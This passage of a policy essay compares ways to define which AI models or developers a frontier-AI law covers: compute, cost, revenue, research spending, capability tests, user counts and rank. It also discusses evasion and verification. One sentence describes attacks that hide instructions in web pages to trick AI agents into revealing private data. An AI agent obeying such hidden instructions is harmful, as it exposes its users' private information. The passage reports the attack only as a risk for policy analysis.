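A verifier with that access might come across an undeclared frontier model, but the bill doesn't require the verifier to check training compute. The verifier also wouldn't visit a company that had concealed its only frontier model, because the duty applies only to companies that acknowledge being large frontier developers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the RAISE Act as Gounardes first introduced it included yearly audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators dropped both.

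Whistleblowers may be the best protection against companies hiding very large training runs. Such a run needs engineers, electricity contracts and tens of thousands of chips, so many people know about it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so whistleblowers would offer less protection if governments lowered the threshold. A company near the threshold could also understate its compute by 10% with only a few employees knowing.

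Chip-based checks could eventually measure compute directly, and Ansari compares several designs. Engineers could adapt the counters already on Nvidia's H100s fairly cheaply, but the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would produce readings that are harder to falsify, though nobody has yet established how much it would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so regulators could not rely on such a system before the early 2030s. He argues that the system need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards.

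Even then, the inspectors would have to find the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities that house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined government could find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and 20,000 can perform 10^26 operations in five months. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, so they should spot 20,000 chips in one building but might miss them if they were split among four.

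The available methods can catch careless mistakes and crude lies by companies that operate openly, but they are not good enough to find a government's secret programme. Ansari notes that the tools most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature.

### Why evasion damages a cap more than a disclosure duty

If Quillback hides a run from New York, it avoids publishing a few documents but risks a penalty of up to $1 million and the embarrassment of being caught. If it hides a run from a government that has banned training above 10^26 operations, it gains a model that no law-abiding competitor can have. A cap therefore gives companies and governments a much stronger reason to cheat, and deterring them requires much better inspection.

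A missed case also does more harm under a cap than under a disclosure law. If a disclosure law should cover ten models and misses one, it still produces information about the other nine, and the tenth model's developer may have published a framework for its other models. But if the purpose of a cap is to prevent any model with a certain dangerous ability, one hidden training run can defeat it. Officials who discover the run later can order the company to publish a late report, but they can't be sure of deleting every copy of the trained model. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to enforce a cap, accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not apply directly to regulatory systems based mainly on liability or on reports under companies' safety frameworks.

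A licence to train is closer to a cap in this respect, at least for a developer that expects a refusal. The EU's presumption is closer to disclosure, since a provider can meet its duties and carry on training. But those duties cost more than publishing a document, so companies near the threshold have more reason to avoid them.

Disclosure laws can still fail because of gaps in their definitions. If most people come to use models distilled from larger ones, or small models that reason for a long time, California and New York could receive careful reports about the large models in the laboratory and very little about the ones people use, even if no company hid anything. Inspectors could not fix this, so legislatures would have to change which models the laws cover.

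## Revenue, cost, capability and other triggers

Instead of compute, a law could use the cost of training a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's capabilities, its number of users, or its rank against other models. Four questions help to compare these triggers: whether a developer can know before training if the law will apply, whether an outsider can check the measure, whether the measure tracks danger, and what behaviour it rewards.

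The first two questions resemble tests that Bommasani and colleagues recommend in their California report. For the second, they cite an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many then showed no sign of complying. Compute does well on the first question and less well on the second. It is only a rough measure of danger, and a compute threshold gives developers an incentive to use smaller training runs and distillation.

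### Training cost

A cost trigger covers models whose training costs more than a set sum, such as the $100 million in California's vetoed SB 1047. A developer can estimate the cost in advance, but the estimate depends on the price it assumes for computation. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, assumed that any training run above 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices, while Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million. SB 1047's cost condition would have excluded some models above 10^26 operations under Heim and Koessler's estimate, but initially none under the Institute's assumption.

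Outsiders would find cost harder to check than operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that developers have no standard method for deciding which activities to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, but according to CSIS, the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. Michigan's bill, which includes a $5 million condition, appears to be aimed at models like R1. A company could bring a $6 million model below that threshold by recording $1.1 million of the cost as general research.

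The cost of training a model is no better a guide to its danger than compute is, and it becomes a worse guide as prices fall. A cost trigger gives companies a reason to use accounting to lower their reported costs. It also encourages them to train models more cheaply, which they want to do anyway.

### Company revenue

A revenue trigger covers developers that earn more than a set amount, as the $500 million tier in California, New York and Illinois does. It is the easiest trigger to apply because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and auditors or tax officials can check the figure.

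Revenue is a poor guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, because a small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees. A revenue trigger also favours developers that rely on investors' money and delay charging customers. The three states use revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

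### Research spending and the case for regulating companies

A third financial trigger is a company's annual spending on AI development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, where they argue that laws on the most advanced AI should regulate companies instead of models or uses. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

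They first argue that training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. By 2025 industry observers estimated that 10 to 20% of compute was used after the main training run, up from about 1%.

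Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any one large model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Rules that apply to each large model separately would miss these cases.

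A company-based law also has less need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report important decisions in between. They compare this with American law, under which regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, while much of banking law applies to the institution because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky.

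Research spending does well on the first of the four questions because a company knows its budget before it starts training. It is harder to check than revenue, since ordinary accounts may not separate general-purpose AI research from other engineering, and officials applying the sample definition would have to judge whether a project aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Research spending tracks the novel risks of the best-funded developers fairly well, but other risks poorly. A company near the threshold would have a reason to label research as product development.

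One objection is that a company could divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such evasion, for example through banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This is a good answer for the largest developers. California and New York already count affiliates' revenue together.

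Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that the law would miss small developers. They concede that regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and say they have no "very good answer". They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

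Bommasani and colleagues published their warning about company size three weeks before this proposal. The warning applies only in part. A spending trigger doesn't count a supermarket's grocery sales, but it still would not cover a small developer with an influential model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a better case for company-wide duties than for a spending trigger. California's SB 53 already combines a compute trigger with duties that extend to a company's security, internal governance and internal use of models. They had called this kind of design a possible "sensible, intermediate step". Replacing the compute trigger with their spending trigger would add companies that spend billions on AI but never train a model above 10^26 operations, and drop companies that pass 10^26 on a smaller budget.

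A newer proposal is for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules under government supervision. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is actively considering one for AI, and its rules would bind all frontier developers. The choice of trigger would arise here too, because someone would still have to define a frontier developer.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger covers a model that reaches a set score on a test, such as one measuring how well it can break into computer networks. AI companies already use such triggers voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capabilities that call for stronger security and controls on release.

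A capability trigger tracks danger more directly than the other triggers, at least for dangers that somebody has thought to test. But a developer can't know the result before training, so the trigger comes too late for rules on how to protect or conduct the run. Outsiders can repeat a test if they have access to the model, though experts don't agree on which tests to trust. President Biden's revoked order had both a compute threshold and a capability definition, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The Institute for Law & AI points out that nobody could apply those words with nearly as much certainty as a count of operations.

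The trigger also gives a company a reason not to check whether its model can help make a weapon, if finding out that it can would bring costly duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the companies for most of what it knows about these risks.

### Number of users

A user trigger covers models that many people or businesses rely on. The EU's Annex XIII includes one among its criteria for designation, and a model with 10,000 business users is presumed to have high impact. The number of users is known only after release. A company that runs its model as an online service can count its customers and show officials the records, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the developer of an openly published model may not know who uses it.

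The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with use. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks that hide instructions in web pages to trick AI agents into revealing private data. If hundreds of millions of people use a system, such an attack could do great damage even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. But the number of users is a poor measure of what one terrorist could do with a model, or of the risk from a model stolen before release. A trigger based on user numbers could also encourage a company to publish its model's parameters, since the company would then have no customers to count.

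### Rank among the leading models

A relative trigger covers the most advanced models, such as the ten trained with the most compute each year. Unlike a fixed threshold, it adjusts as technology improves. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the government had to raise the threshold repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless.

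However, a developer can't know in March whether ten larger models will appear by December. Outsiders can't check the ranking without figures from every competitor. Rank also reflects how new a model is rather than how dangerous it is, and a company could avoid the rules by staying just behind its rivals.

Brundage and colleagues rank by performance instead, and count a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, which in effect means matching last year's best score. If the best score on a set of tests rises from 50 to 80 in a year, every system that scores at least 50 qualifies. If it rises only from 78 to 80, a system needs at least 78, and few will qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that when progress slows, the definition covers very few systems, however dangerous the rest may be.

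The Institute for Law & AI discusses a related trigger for models that regulators don't yet understand. American chemicals law is somewhat similar, as it restricts the manufacture of any substance that isn't on an official list. The trigger would stop applying to a model once officials understood its abilities and risks well enough, but someone would have to decide when that was.

### Three developers

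Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice of trigger matters.

The first is a company with $50 billion in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Its only notable model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which costs about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's price for computation. The model is mediocre at most tasks but very good at breaking into the software that runs power stations. It has 3,000 business customers.

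The second is a start-up with no revenue. It spends $300 million of investors' money in a year, including $140 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Its unreleased model is nearly as good as the leading models at most tasks, including hacking.

The third is a university with $3 billion in annual revenue, much of it from tuition and a hospital. Its researchers train a model on viral genomes, using 3 × 10^23 operations at a cost of about $210,000. The model predicts which mutations would help a virus escape the immune system, and a few hundred laboratories use it.

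| Trigger | Rich company, small dangerous model | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 model | University, biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences | No | No | Yes |
| Training cost above $100 million | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | Yes, unless exempt |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes | No | No |
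| Dangerous capability in a test | Yes, after training | Yes, after training | Yes, after training, if the test covers biology |
| At least 10,000 business users | No | No, before release | No |
| Ten largest training runs of the year | No | Uncertain | No |
| General performance within a year of the best | No | Yes, after training | No |

Only the capability trigger covers all three, and only after training and with the right tests. The revenue trigger covers the university for reasons unrelated to its model. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York exempts universities' academic research and California does not. This university doesn't need an exemption in California, because its model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

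The start-up's rank depends on the year. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 23 new models above 10^26 operations in 2027, so a model at 2 × 10^26 could easily miss the top ten.

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a trigger that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare small businesses could use revenue, one meant to prevent misuse could use test results, and one addressing society's dependence on a model could use the number of users. Frontier AI laws often have several of these purposes at once, which makes the choice difficult.

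### Combining triggers

Legislators can narrow a law with an "and" rule, which requires a model or developer to meet several conditions at once. California's full duties apply only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, so none of the three developers has the full duties. The start-up has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and the other two have none. The rule spares companies that can't afford compliance, but it leaves out dangerous models. A developer can also escape the full duties by staying below whichever threshold is easier.

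An "or" rule widens a law's scope, because meeting any one condition is enough. The spring 2024 drafts of SB 1047 used an "or" rule based on compute or equivalent performance, while the final bill used an "and" rule based on compute and cost.

A law that applied to developers with either a model trained on more than 10^26 operations or $1 billion in AI research spending would cover both the start-up and the rich company. Adding the revoked order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would cover the university too. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks. The biological threshold would create more unnecessary work, since it would also cover laboratories with harmless models and no compliance staff. Officials could quickly exempt these laboratories, but they would need technical knowledge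 that governments are short of.

Compute can also serve as a first filter: developers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous capabilities, and the results determine whether heavier duties follow. By contrast, a rule that applies only to models with both high compute and a dangerous capability imposes no duties until somebody finds the capability, so a developer still has a reason not to test. Under a filter, the start-up would have to test its model for hacking ability and then protect it according to the results. The tests would cost money and might delay the release, and a filter set at 10^26 operations would still miss the other two developers.

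With the three-part "or" rule as the filter, all three models would have to be tested. The rich company could easily pay for its test. A serious biological evaluation might cost the university more than the $210,000 it spent on training, so the state might have to pay for the test or run it itself.
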